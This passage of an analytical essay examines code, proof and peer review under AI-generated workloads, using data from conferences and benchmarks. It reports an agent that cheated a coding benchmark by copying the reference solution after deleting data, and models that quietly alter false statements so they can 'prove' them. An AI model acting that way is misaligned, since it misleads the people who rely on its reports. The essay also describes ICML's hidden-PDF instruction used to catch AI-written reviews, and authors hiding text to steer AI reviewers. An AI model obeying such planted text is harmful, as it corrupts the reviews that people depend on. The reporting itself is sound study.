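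These limits are sensible, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. SmartBear sold the review software that the Cisco developers used. The study also counted only the defects that reviewers found, without knowing how many the code contained. A reviewer may go quickly because the code is simple and has few defects, or slow down after finding several. Either would produce the same pattern even if speed had no effect. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to give different reviewers the same code with known defects and assign their reading speeds at random.

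In LinearB's data, a quarter of agent-written changes are longer than 293 lines. If 400 lines an hour is roughly right, reviewing a 293-line change takes about 44 minutes, and someone who spent four hours a day on review could get through five.

### AI-written peer reviews

Peer reviewers can have AI write their entire reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had fully generated 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or nearly 16,000. The estimate depends on the detector's error rate, and it doesn't measure rule violations because ICLR did not ban AI assistance. ICLR ran two detectors of its own and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs could consider these flags along with other signs of low quality, such as an unusually short review.

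ICML took a stricter approach in 2026. It divided reviewers into a group that could use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, and a group that had agreed not to use it at all. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how ICML then caught reviewers in the second group who broke their promise:

1. The organizers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
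2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, where a person wouldn't see it but an AI model would, to include both phrases in any review.
3. They searched the submitted reviews for the two phrases assigned to each paper.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely reporting it.

The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, 398 of whom were reviewing as a condition of submitting papers. ICML rejected all 497 of those papers.

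The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of the total, but this understates how many reviewers broke the rule. The total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The instruction also worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and kept the model's wording, and even then it could fail. In the organizers' tests, most models followed it more than 80 percent of the time. The trick was also public for most of the review period, and anyone who knew about it could avoid it.

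None of this shows that the flagged reviewers were rubber-stamping. A reviewer may read a paper closely, decide what is wrong with it and then ask a model to turn rough notes into clear English. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews. The 51 reviewers whom ICML caught using AI in more than half of their reviews are more likely to have delegated the judgment as well, but even this is an inference. A reviewer can also skim a paper and write a vague review without AI. A better test would be to ask reviewers about a specific step in the paper, or to see whether they notice an error the organizers know about.

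### What an approval is worth

It is difficult to tell from approvals alone how carefully people review. Suppose 5 percent of items are defective and reviewers approve 98 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 items, they approve 931 sound items plus anywhere from 0 to 50 defective ones, depending on how many they miss.

| Defects caught | Defective items approved | Approval rate | Approved items that are defective |
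|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 94.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 25 | 95.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 40 | 97.1% | 4.1% |
| None | 50 | 98.1% | 5.1% |

When the share of defects caught falls from 80 to 20 percent, an approved item becomes almost four times as likely to be defective, but the approval rate rises by only three percentage points. A manager would probably not notice the rise, or might attribute it to better work from the AI. In the last row, reviewers reject only sound items, so approved items are slightly more likely to be defective than unreviewed ones.

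### How good review was before AI

A skeptic can reply that review was never very reliable, so AI has not spoiled it. In 2014, NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 percent. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35 percent. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent. In that experiment, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

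The conference had grown more than fivefold between the two experiments, yet its decisions were no less consistent. This is evidence against the NeurIPS chairs' worry that recruiting many new reviewers makes decisions noisier, at least for growth up to 2021. But disagreement doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness, because two committees can read a paper closely, agree that it is correct and still disagree about whether it is important enough to accept.

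Code review was also less of a safeguard than many people assumed. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Managers and developers said its main purpose was to find defects, but only 14 percent of the 570 review comments in the study were about defects, mostly small logic mistakes. Twice as many suggested improvements to the code, such as making it easier to read. Reviews also helped teammates understand one another's work, a benefit that is lost when reviewers approve code without reading it.

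Rubber-stamping does the most harm where review used to work well. In the example above, if fatigue halves the share of defects that reviewers catch from 80 to 40 percent, the share of approved items that are defective nearly triples, from 1.1 to 3.1 percent. If reviewers were catching only 20 percent of defects, halving that raises the defective share only from 4.1 to 4.6 percent. Even where review never worked well, AI can increase the harm by producing more work, since ten times as many items at the same defect rate contain ten times as many defects.

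### Breaks and workload limits

According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, Mackworth found that urging people to be attentive had no effect on the decline in vigilance, while a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed it. In another experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes made the decline much smaller and took up about a tenth of the working time.

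Limits on session length are therefore worth trying, but they can only restore the performance of a fresh reviewer. In Anthropic's test, that would have meant catching about 17 percent of dangerous commands instead of 5. Asking people fewer, more important questions might help more. The high rejection rate for plans suggests users take more interest in deciding what an agent should do than in approving each command.

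### Planted defects

Airports, hospitals and software teams can plant targets so that reviewers see them more often. Wolfe and colleagues tried this with simulated baggage screening. Among 1,000 pictures, 2 percent of which contained a target, they inserted ten short bursts of 40 pictures, half of which contained one. During the bursts, they told people whether their answers were right. Misses of rare targets fell to the level seen when targets were common. Of the seven remedies Wolfe's team tested, only this one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

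Along with the improvement, people raised more false alarms, which can be a serious drawback when defects are rare. Suppose ten items in 1,000 are defective, and planting raises the share that reviewers catch from 50 to 80 percent but also raises false alarms from 2 to 5 percent of sound items. Reviewers would catch three more defects and wrongly reject about 30 more sound items. That might be worthwhile for a payment system but not for a website's color scheme.

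Planted items also take time to review. If 1 percent of the real work is defective, a team can raise the defect rate to 10 percent by adding ten planted defects for every 100 real items, but it would have to add 98 to reach 50 percent. The effect of a short burst of planted defects wears off within a few dozen items, so a team would have to keep adding more.

The type of defect also matters. As the water bottle experiment suggests, planted typing errors are unlikely to keep reviewers alert to a wrong specification. Teams would need to plant plausible versions of the mistakes they most want people to catch, such as a theorem with a missing case or a payment retry that charges the customer twice. They would also need to ensure nobody merged one by accident.

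Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right increased the rarity effect, probably because it kept confirming that nearly everything was fine. In Wolfe's experiment, people received feedback only during the bursts, when targets were common.

Planted errors can also measure how much reviewers miss, as in the proposed test of OpenAI's formal statements, but a precise measurement needs many of them. A reviewer who caught 16 of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent, so a team should usually combine several reviewers' results before drawing conclusions.

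### Second readers

A second reader, like a second proof checker, helps only by catching what the first one misses, and people tend to miss the same things. Chen and Howe report that in Wolfe's rare-target experiments, two people searching the same images performed no better than the stronger of the two alone. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second reader who sees the same reassuring label may make the same mistake.

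Chen and Howe compared second readers with planted targets. Their volunteers searched for imitation tumors that appeared in 4 percent of images. In one arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and planted targets raised the share of images with a tumor to 44 percent. Initial readers did about the same amount of work in both arrangements. Planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve readers' ability to tell images with tumors from those without. Chen and Howe had hoped to show that planting was better, but concluded that it did not merit a clinical trial. Their volunteers were not radiologists, and each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers.

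A second reader would probably add more by doing a different task from the first. For a formal theorem, one expert could compare the Lean statement with the paper while another, who had not seen the paper, wrote out in ordinary language what the Lean statement says. The second expert would be less likely to overlook a missing assumption because they would have no expectation of what the statement should mean. This takes more expert time than a quick approval, and a team could plant errors to test whether it catches enough additional mistakes to justify the extra time.

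### Rewards and penalties

Conferences have also tried to give reviewers stronger reasons to be careful. In 2026 ICML offered free registration to the top quarter of reviewers and warned that those who failed in their duties could have all their own papers rejected, according to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. These incentives may deter people from ignoring the task, but they are less likely to help a conscientious reviewer who is tired or trusts a machine too much. Organizers can also punish only what they can detect. They may catch a reviewer who pastes in an AI-written report, but probably not one who skims the paper and writes a plausible report by hand.

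## Whether AI reviewers can take over the remaining judgment

AI reviewers don't get tired or bored, and a conference can run as many of them as it can pay for. If they could eventually judge proofs, programs and papers as well as experts do, the shortage of experts would last only until reviewing software caught up with the software that produces the work.

AI review is already cheaper than human review. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the system finished in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. At the three hours and $100 an hour assumed earlier, one human review costs $300.

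AI reviewers also find many problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open AI models, includes a test in which eleven models looked for 717 known problems in 200 mathematics preprints. GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 77 percent of them and 45 of the 47 serious ones. People who expect AI to end the shortage can add that an AI reviewer only has to do as well as the busy expert who would otherwise read the paper.

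### How an AI reviewer checks a proof

The simplest method is to give a model the whole proof and ask for mistakes. Because the answer varies from one run to the next, many systems repeat the reading and reject the proof if any run finds an error. If each run independently catches an error with probability r, then k runs catch it with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

When r is two-thirds, three runs would catch 96 percent of errors. Repetition also increases false alarms. If each run independently rejected 10 percent of correct proofs, eight runs would reject 57 percent of them.

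A model can also ignore the proof and search for a counterexample to the theorem. Anyone can check a counterexample, often with a short calculation. For example, substituting zeros refutes the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows them. But a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the theorem is true, and if the theorem is true, searching for counterexamples can't reveal a faulty proof.

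Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow an idea from proof assistants and split the proof into small claims:

1. A model rewrites the proof in ordinary language as a set of short modules. Each one states its assumptions, its conclusion, the argument between them and any other modules it relies on.
2. The model judges each module separately, taking the modules it relies on as correct.
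3. Another call to the model weighs the reported errors and can ignore typos if the user cares only about serious mistakes.
4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one solution to an Olympiad problem, an early result established that a certain set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma relied on the stronger claim that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which does not follow, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The error is easy to miss in a long proof, but it stands out when a module puts the assumption next to the conclusion.

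Unlike Lean's kernel, the model can be wrong about a module. The rewriting also brings back the problem of faithfulness, because the model may repair a faulty step as it translates. To guard against this, Barkallah and colleagues can have the model compare the two versions and correct any differences. For research problems, they also have it check that the proof addresses the problem as set.

### How AI verdicts compare with those of referees

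Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which expert referees had found 24 distinct errors. A single run gave these results:

| Method | Referees' errors found | AI reports that matched a referee's error |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% |

Splitting the proof helped the model find about 16 errors instead of 13, but it still missed eight. Repeating the checks raised the share of errors found from 66 to only 71 percent. If the runs had been independent, just one more run would have raised it to 88 percent. All the runs used the same rewritten proof, so none of them could find an error that the rewriting had removed.

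A difference of three errors is small, and the test excluded proofs the referees disagreed on, which might have been harder for an AI reviewer. The test also used GPT-5.5, which newer models have since surpassed. On 100 arXiv papers whose authors later corrected errors in them, a smaller model missed about 40 percent of the known errors even after eight runs.

GPT-6 Astra's 77 percent is more impressive, but the test in *K2-Horizon* made high scores easier by not penalizing false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, compared with two to seven for the other models. Most of the known problems came from corrections in later versions of the preprints. Some of these preprints date from 2024 and 2025, so a model may have seen the corrected versions in training. The test also could not include errors that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones a reviewer is most needed to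 find.

Even with these advantages, GPT-6 Astra found every known problem in only 46 percent of the papers. In 12 percent of the papers, it also described each problem correctly, including how serious it was.

Models did worst on claims in the surrounding text. The average model found 50 percent of the problems in theorems and other formal results, but only 35 percent of the places where the text claimed more than the mathematics supported.

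Omissions are also hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be missing. The faulty sorting specification had the same kind of defect, a missing requirement.

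### Why recent papers seem to have fewer errors

AI checks may already be improving mathematics papers before anyone else reads them. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a study of this in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and classified how serious it was.

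| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Literal gap, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last figure represents two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 1 percent. The share with minor errors also fell by almost half, so luck is unlikely to explain the drop.

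Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which would mean the papers had improved. This fits what colleagues report doing. But more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and errors in AI-written arguments may be harder for a model to find. The two samples may also differ in subject, and GPT-6.1 Sol may have learned about some of the older errors from corrections in its training data.

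Even if Gehrunger's main explanation is right, the true error rate probably fell by less than the table suggests. Suppose 10 percent of papers have a major error and an AI search can find 60 percent of those errors. The search flags 6 percent of papers. If three-quarters of authors run the same search and fix everything it finds, it will flag only 1.5 percent. Another 4 percent of papers have errors the search can't find, so the true error rate falls from 10 to 5.5 percent, a drop of 45 percent, while the share of papers flagged drops by 75 percent.

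Researchers could separate these explanations by asking authors whether they ran an AI check and by having experts referee a random sample from each period without seeing the AI's findings.

### Faster code reviews

In software, AI reviewers seem to speed up decisions without making reviews better. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects that moved from human review to review by language models and then by AI agents. Teams tended to decide faster when an agent started the review or several agents took part, but review quality did not improve.

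A team that gets equally good reviews in less time has still gained review capacity. But the teams were not assigned at random, and they may have used agents mostly for changes that were easy to decide on. How often developers accept an agent's comments would not settle the question either, because an agent can suggest ten useful small fixes and miss the most important flaw.

AI can sometimes recognize when a program passed its tests in a way nobody wanted. *K2-Horizon* used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine every step of 500 successful attempts by its own model at a coding benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 24, or 4.8 percent, as cheating. In one case, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found the benchmark's solution on GitHub and used it to finish the task.

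No test of the final result could have caught this, because the result was right. But GPT-5.6 Sol had a clear rule to apply and a reference solution for comparison, and reviewers of new software seldom have either. Nobody will know how many cases it missed unless people also review the 476 attempts it cleared.

### Trials with authors and reviewers

AAAI surveyed authors and committee members about AI and human reviews and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The biggest lead, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for spotting technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasizing minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

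Committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. About 47 percent said the AI review raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it changed their evaluation of the paper. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews improved the committee's decisions.

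Users of a public reviewing tool were less enthusiastic. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, collected votes on comments from 1,360 AI reviews. About 59 percent of the votes were positive, and most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

Randomized trials give better evidence of what AI feedback changes, but so far they have tested AI as an adviser. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a trial in which randomly chosen arXiv authors received AI feedback on their papers and posted 12.55 percent more revisions within a month than the control group. Since few authors revise that soon, this came to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the trial at 31,020 manuscripts. A revision can fix a serious mistake or a misspelled name, so the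 count alone doesn't show how much the papers improved.

ICLR also ran its 2025 AI feedback system for reviewers as a randomized trial. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), about half of the reviews received feedback, usually three or four comments. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) explains that the system checked reviews for vague criticism, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone. Reviewers still judged the papers themselves, so the trial cannot show whether AI could have done so.

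NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 in which some reviewers work with an AI model under minimal guidance and others under more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. This blind assessment avoids one weakness of the AAAI survey, but a person still writes each review.

### Mistakes that AI systems share

AI reviewers often miss the same things. In *K2-Horizon*, 72 of the 717 problems were missed by all eleven models. If the models had missed problems independently, the expected number would have been less than one. Some problems are harder than others, so similar training may not be the main cause of the overlap, but a panel of these models would have missed the 72 problems either way.

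Using several different models catches more errors than running one model repeatedly. Litvak ran the same models three times and caught nothing new. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best model caught 71.6 percent of them, and six models together caught 83.3 percent.

These tests used errors that people made or planted. When AI also writes the work, an AI reviewer may share the misunderstanding that caused the error. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on this in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times, and confirmed 26 errors. Encouragingly, no proposition went wrong in all three runs. But four went wrong in two runs, whereas unrelated errors would have produced about 0.5 such cases on average. Some of this excess is probably because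 some propositions are harder than others.

The AI proofs also cited similar definitions and earlier results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.68 between two AI runs and 0.37 between an AI run and the standard human proofs. An AI reviewer might therefore accept a familiar line of argument that a person would question. Torres describes a protein design team that had one agent review the others' work. This helped, but the reviewer shared some of the other agents' assumptions.

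AI reviews of unrelated papers are also unusually alike. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were at least 37 percent more similar to one another than human reviews were, and that AI reviewers often used identical wording for very different papers. A conference that replaced three people with three copies of one model would get fewer than three independent opinions. Authors can also try to steer AI reviewers with hidden text, which has already appeared in published papers.

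### When experts and AI disagree

An expert's verdict can be the wrong standard for judging an AI reviewer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers first looked wrong, but the experts rechecked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions matched GPT-6 Astra's answers.

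Some of the apparent false alarms on the First Proof proofs could likewise be real errors that the referees missed. But the physicists rechecked their solutions because GPT-6 Astra's answers differed from theirs. If the model had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have looked right and the physicists would have had no reason to recheck.

Experts have also overruled AI judges. In the Euclid study, an AI judge reported 29 errors, and expert review reduced the total to 26. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a harder grading task, assessing the code that accompanies research-level proofs. A new AI grading method raised agreement with human evaluators from 54.2 to 63.3 percent, but the method and the evaluators still disagreed on more than a third of cases.

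AI graders do much better when they have an answer to compare with, but new research comes without a reference solution or a marking scheme. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cites work in which a model matched experts when given both, and finds that even cheap models can do pass-or-fail grading with a reference solution.

In *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, the AI judge agreed with two experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But it seemed to miss subtle errors in definitions, which can make a formal statement unfaithful.

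### Errors and intentions

The physicists could settle their disagreements with GPT-6 Astra by redoing the calculation. Many other reported errors can also be settled by checking, which takes far less work than finding them. But if an expert spent ten minutes on each of the 15 problems GPT-6 Astra reports in a typical paper, checking them would take two and a half hours, almost as long as the three-hour conference review assumed earlier.

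No calculation can settle what an author meant. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested AI models on randomly chosen mathematical conjectures. Some of the counterexamples were so simple, such as a ring of five points, that the conjectures' authors had probably meant something else. The models often noted that they had refuted the conjecture only as written, and listed changes that would rescue it. An author can pick the intended version from such a list in a minute, but a reviewer without access to the author has to guess. The same question arises in Gehrunger's study, where the AI found a literal gap in more than a quarter of the older papers even though the intent seemed clear.

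Models can also be too lenient. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when researchers ask models to prove false statements, some add an assumption or reinterpret a term, call the change "standard" and then prove the altered statement. An AI reviewer that made similar changes while comparing a formal statement with a paper could approve one that doesn't match the paper.

Importance is harder still to judge, because even the author can't say how important a paper is. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers made more comments on weaker papers. The best system did so 83 percent of the time when they compared well-regarded papers with poorly regarded ones, as measured by citations, review scores and conference decisions. When they compared only papers highlighted by conferences with papers rejected by them, the figure was 66 percent, and the margin of error included 50 percent, the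 rate expected by chance.

Chandra and colleagues say that current AI agents lack physicists' shared sense of which problems are interesting and tend to focus on details people would find dull. They present this as an impression from experience, and it could soon be out of date. Even so, testing whether AI had acquired this sense would require a standard, and the only one available is the opinion of experts, who often disagree about what is important.

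### A test of whether AI can judge faithfulness

Faithfulness is easier to test than importance because authors can say what they meant. People still make the final judgment. For a benchmark of 68 open problems, Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the statements into Lean, then reviewed the translations itself. It warned that its reviewers were not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

A convincing test would record the intended meaning before anyone saw a formal statement:

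1. Authors of unpublished theorems write down how their results should treat awkward cases, such as zero, an empty set or a calculation that uses division.
2. AI systems translate the theorems into Lean. Experts identify the unfaithful translations and plant more errors of the same kinds, including omissions.
3. AI reviewers judge every statement without seeing the authors' notes. A separate group of experts does the same at the speed they would normally work.
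4. The authors settle every disagreement. They also check a random sample of the statements that everyone approved, in case the AI and the experts made the same mistake.

The most important measure of an AI reviewer is the share of unfaithful statements it approves. To be 95 percent confident that this share is below 1 percent, researchers would need to test the AI on about 300 unfaithful statements, and it would have to catch all of them. Even catching all 24 errors from First Proof would have been consistent with a miss rate of up to 12 percent. The AI should also not reject so many faithful statements that checking false alarms takes up all the time it saves experts.

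Each AI system should judge both its own translations and those of other systems. If it misses more errors in its own, it tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, and users should have a different system check its translations.

A good result would apply only to the kinds of statement in the test. An AI reviewer that was reliable on number theory built from Mathlib's definitions might fail on a theorem that needs 5,000 lines of new definitions. The test would be harder to run for a hospital booking system, because the staff who use the system may be unable to list the awkward cases in advance.

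## Whether authors should carry more of the cost of checking

Conferences and journals can try to reduce how much judgment they need, instead of looking for more of it from people or AI. Some people think experts are short of time mainly because authors give up almost nothing by submitting work, while reviewers spend hours on each submission. If they are right, the remedy is to limit submissions or to make authors do more before an expert reads their work.

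Suppose getting a paper accepted is worth 400 hours of work to its author. If writing the paper takes 200 hours, it is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 50 percent. If AI cuts the writing to ten hours, that threshold falls to 2.5 percent. Three reviewers still spend five hours each on the paper, and the author doesn't count those 15 hours when deciding whether to write it. Reviewing takes 30 hours per accepted paper when the chance of acceptance is 50 percent, and 600 hours when it is 2.5 percent.

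### STOC's limit of five papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules more than most. For the June 2027 meeting, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must also give their names, make their papers public and record a video explanation. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the rules changed because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The 99-member program committee voted to adopt the rules, which it calls experiments.

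STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. It then listed 1,665, about 17 for each committee member. The count predates the deadline for videos, so some of these may since have dropped out.

Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit, but a limit of five can't do much about growth of this kind. It mainly stops a few people from submitting dozens. If everyone who used to submit one paper submits two, the total doubles without anyone reaching the limit.

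Fewer than 0.2 percent of ICLR's 2026 authors submitted more than 20 papers. Many of them had acceptance rates well below average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. ICLR's new limit of 20 papers per author should therefore remove some weak papers and hardly any good ones, but few papers overall. According to STOC, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. That figure may include papers over the limit that ICLR later removed.

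A much lower limit, such as five papers per author, would reduce volume more, but a professor who works with eight students could then be an author on only five of their papers. ICLR set its limit as high as 20 partly because junior researchers can't always control which papers their supervisor expects to join.

### What limits do to newcomers

ICLR has a stricter rule for teams in which nobody qualifies as a reviewer, usually because none of them has published at a major machine learning venue. Each of these authors may submit only one such paper. If they submit more and don't withdraw the extras, ICLR rejects papers at random until everyone is within the limit.

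The rule does fall on newcomers, but everyone still gets one attempt. The newsletter writer siddevic therefore goes too far in *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* in objecting that such restrictions are effectively "locking out" new researchers. ICLR rejected a quarter of the 2026 papers from teams with no qualified reviewer without full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. It still calls many of these teams' papers excellent, and if the usual acceptance rate was 30 percent, it accepted about 440 of them.

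The saving is also small. Only about 8 percent of ICLR's 2026 submissions came from such teams whose authors had submitted more than one paper, so the rule could have removed at most 8 percent. If each affected author had submitted two papers, it would have removed 4 percent.

Newcomers can escape the limit by adding as a co-author a qualified reviewer who did none of the work. ICLR admits that its rule encourages such "gift authorships" and asks people to report them. The 20-paper limit stops any one researcher from doing this on a very large scale.

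STOC treats newcomers and established authors alike, but it has given up anonymous submission. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But reviewers may trust a famous name more than an unknown one, which matters most when they have little time to read.

### Explaining the result

Tao proposes a test to screen for understanding. He thinks a result should be published only if its authors can show that they are able to give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that credits earlier work. He would apply this test even to a formally verified proof, which he considers incomplete until somebody can explain it.

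STOC's video requirement is a milder version. The *Author Video Instructions* ask for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible, covering why the problem matters, the main ideas and the hardest steps. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

Requiring a recorded talk works better than charging a fee because it takes more work for authors who don't yet understand their results. Someone who spent a year on a theorem can explain it with little preparation, while someone who got it from a chatbot last week has to learn it first. But a recorded speaker can read from a script that AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. Two experts could instead question an author live for ten minutes, which would take 20 minutes of expert time. That adds up to 555 hours for all 1,665 papers, or about 67 hours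 for 200 papers close to acceptance.

Videos also take up authors' time, and many authors are reviewers. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished talk for the previous meeting. STOC now accepts a simple Zoom recording, which might take four hours to prepare. If each paper gets 15 hours of review, the requirement saves time overall only if it deters at least 21 percent of submissions or makes reviews shorter. Only about 7 percent of viewers watched Huiberts's video to the end. Reviewers have more reason to keep watching than people on YouTube, but STOC doesn't require them to watch.

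A poor talk can also mislead. Dolores-Cuenca notes in *A new type of paper mill* (2026) that a speaker may be nervous, inexperienced or working in a foreign language. STOC nevertheless lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. It would be fairer to treat a poor talk as a reason to ask the author written questions.

Dolores-Cuenca's main worry is that companies could use AI to produce correct papers and sell the authorship. A talk would expose a buyer who had not studied the paper, but a buyer who had learned to explain it well would pass, because a talk tests what authors understand and not where the result came from. Readers would still get their explanation, but a hiring committee would credit the buyer for someone else's work.

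Tao's rule would have kept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis out of journals, at least at first, because Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of it. This would have done little harm, since the proof was public and certified anyway. The rule would do more harm to an unknown author with a correct but unexplained proof of a minor theorem, because few people would volunteer to work through it. The rule is easier to accept if it applies to journals and conferences while public collections stay open to everyone. Tao mentions one such collection, the Palomar registry of formalized proofs.

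### Reviewing in return for submitting

ICML requires authors to help with reviewing in return for having their own papers reviewed. They must nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers must serve as a reviewer or organizer. Authors who fail in these duties risk having their own papers rejected, as happened to many who broke ICML's AI rule. As at ICLR, the requirement adds reviewers as submissions grow, but it cannot ensure that they review well.

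ICML also makes it harder to split one result into several papers. The program chairs, Agarwal and colleagues, say that authors must treat their other ICML submissions as earlier work. If two submissions are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, so reviewers can see how much each adds.

For serious abuse, such as submitting low-quality AI-generated papers, ICML may reject every paper that shares an author with the offending one, whether or not that author knew about the abuse. Group leaders therefore have a strong reason to read what their students submit. The penalty can also affect someone with no power over the offender, such as a student whose supervisor is an author on another group's bad paper.

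### Supplying a formal proof

Mathematicians have mostly relied on requests to authors. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published in June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks authors to disclose their tools, give precise references and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate." Authors remain responsible for correctness whatever tools they use. More than 2,600 people have signed the declaration.

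A formal proof screens for correctness but not importance, and in fields that Mathlib doesn't cover, judging the formal statement can take longer than an ordinary review. The words "where feasible" matter for this reason, and because a strict rule would burden authors without access to the best AI systems.

Alper and colleagues suggest that mathematical organizations might also require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-generated work, or outside review before submission. The descriptions would save referees' time. Outside review might not, because the reviewers would come from the same small group of experts, but it would help if one careful reading replaced several by different journals.

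### What employers reward

Authors would write fewer papers if long publication lists did less for their careers. Harlev (2026) reports in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that monthly postings to arXiv, the main online archive of mathematics preprints, have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, spent three weeks with an adviser improving an AI-assisted proof and grew anxious that someone else would publish first. Anyone who takes the time to write well risks losing the credit and a job, so everyone has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to slow down.

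Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones, chosen by the candidate. The group also wants committees to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk.

Similar rules already exist in hiring and funding. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European committees and funders look closely at only a few papers, often three, although Huiberts encountered this in only one or two job applications. Fortnow once asked candidates to upload a single paper but isn't sure someone always read it.

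A candidate can still gain by writing many papers and submitting the best three, but each extra paper helps less. If quality varies at random, the chance that a candidate's nth paper is among their best three so far is 3/n, which is 50 percent for the sixth paper and 10 percent for the thirtieth. Testing candidates on the three papers they choose also gives them a reason to spend time understanding those papers instead of writing more. Unlike conference limits, the proposal doesn't stop anybody from submitting a good paper.

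### Ending payments for bug reports

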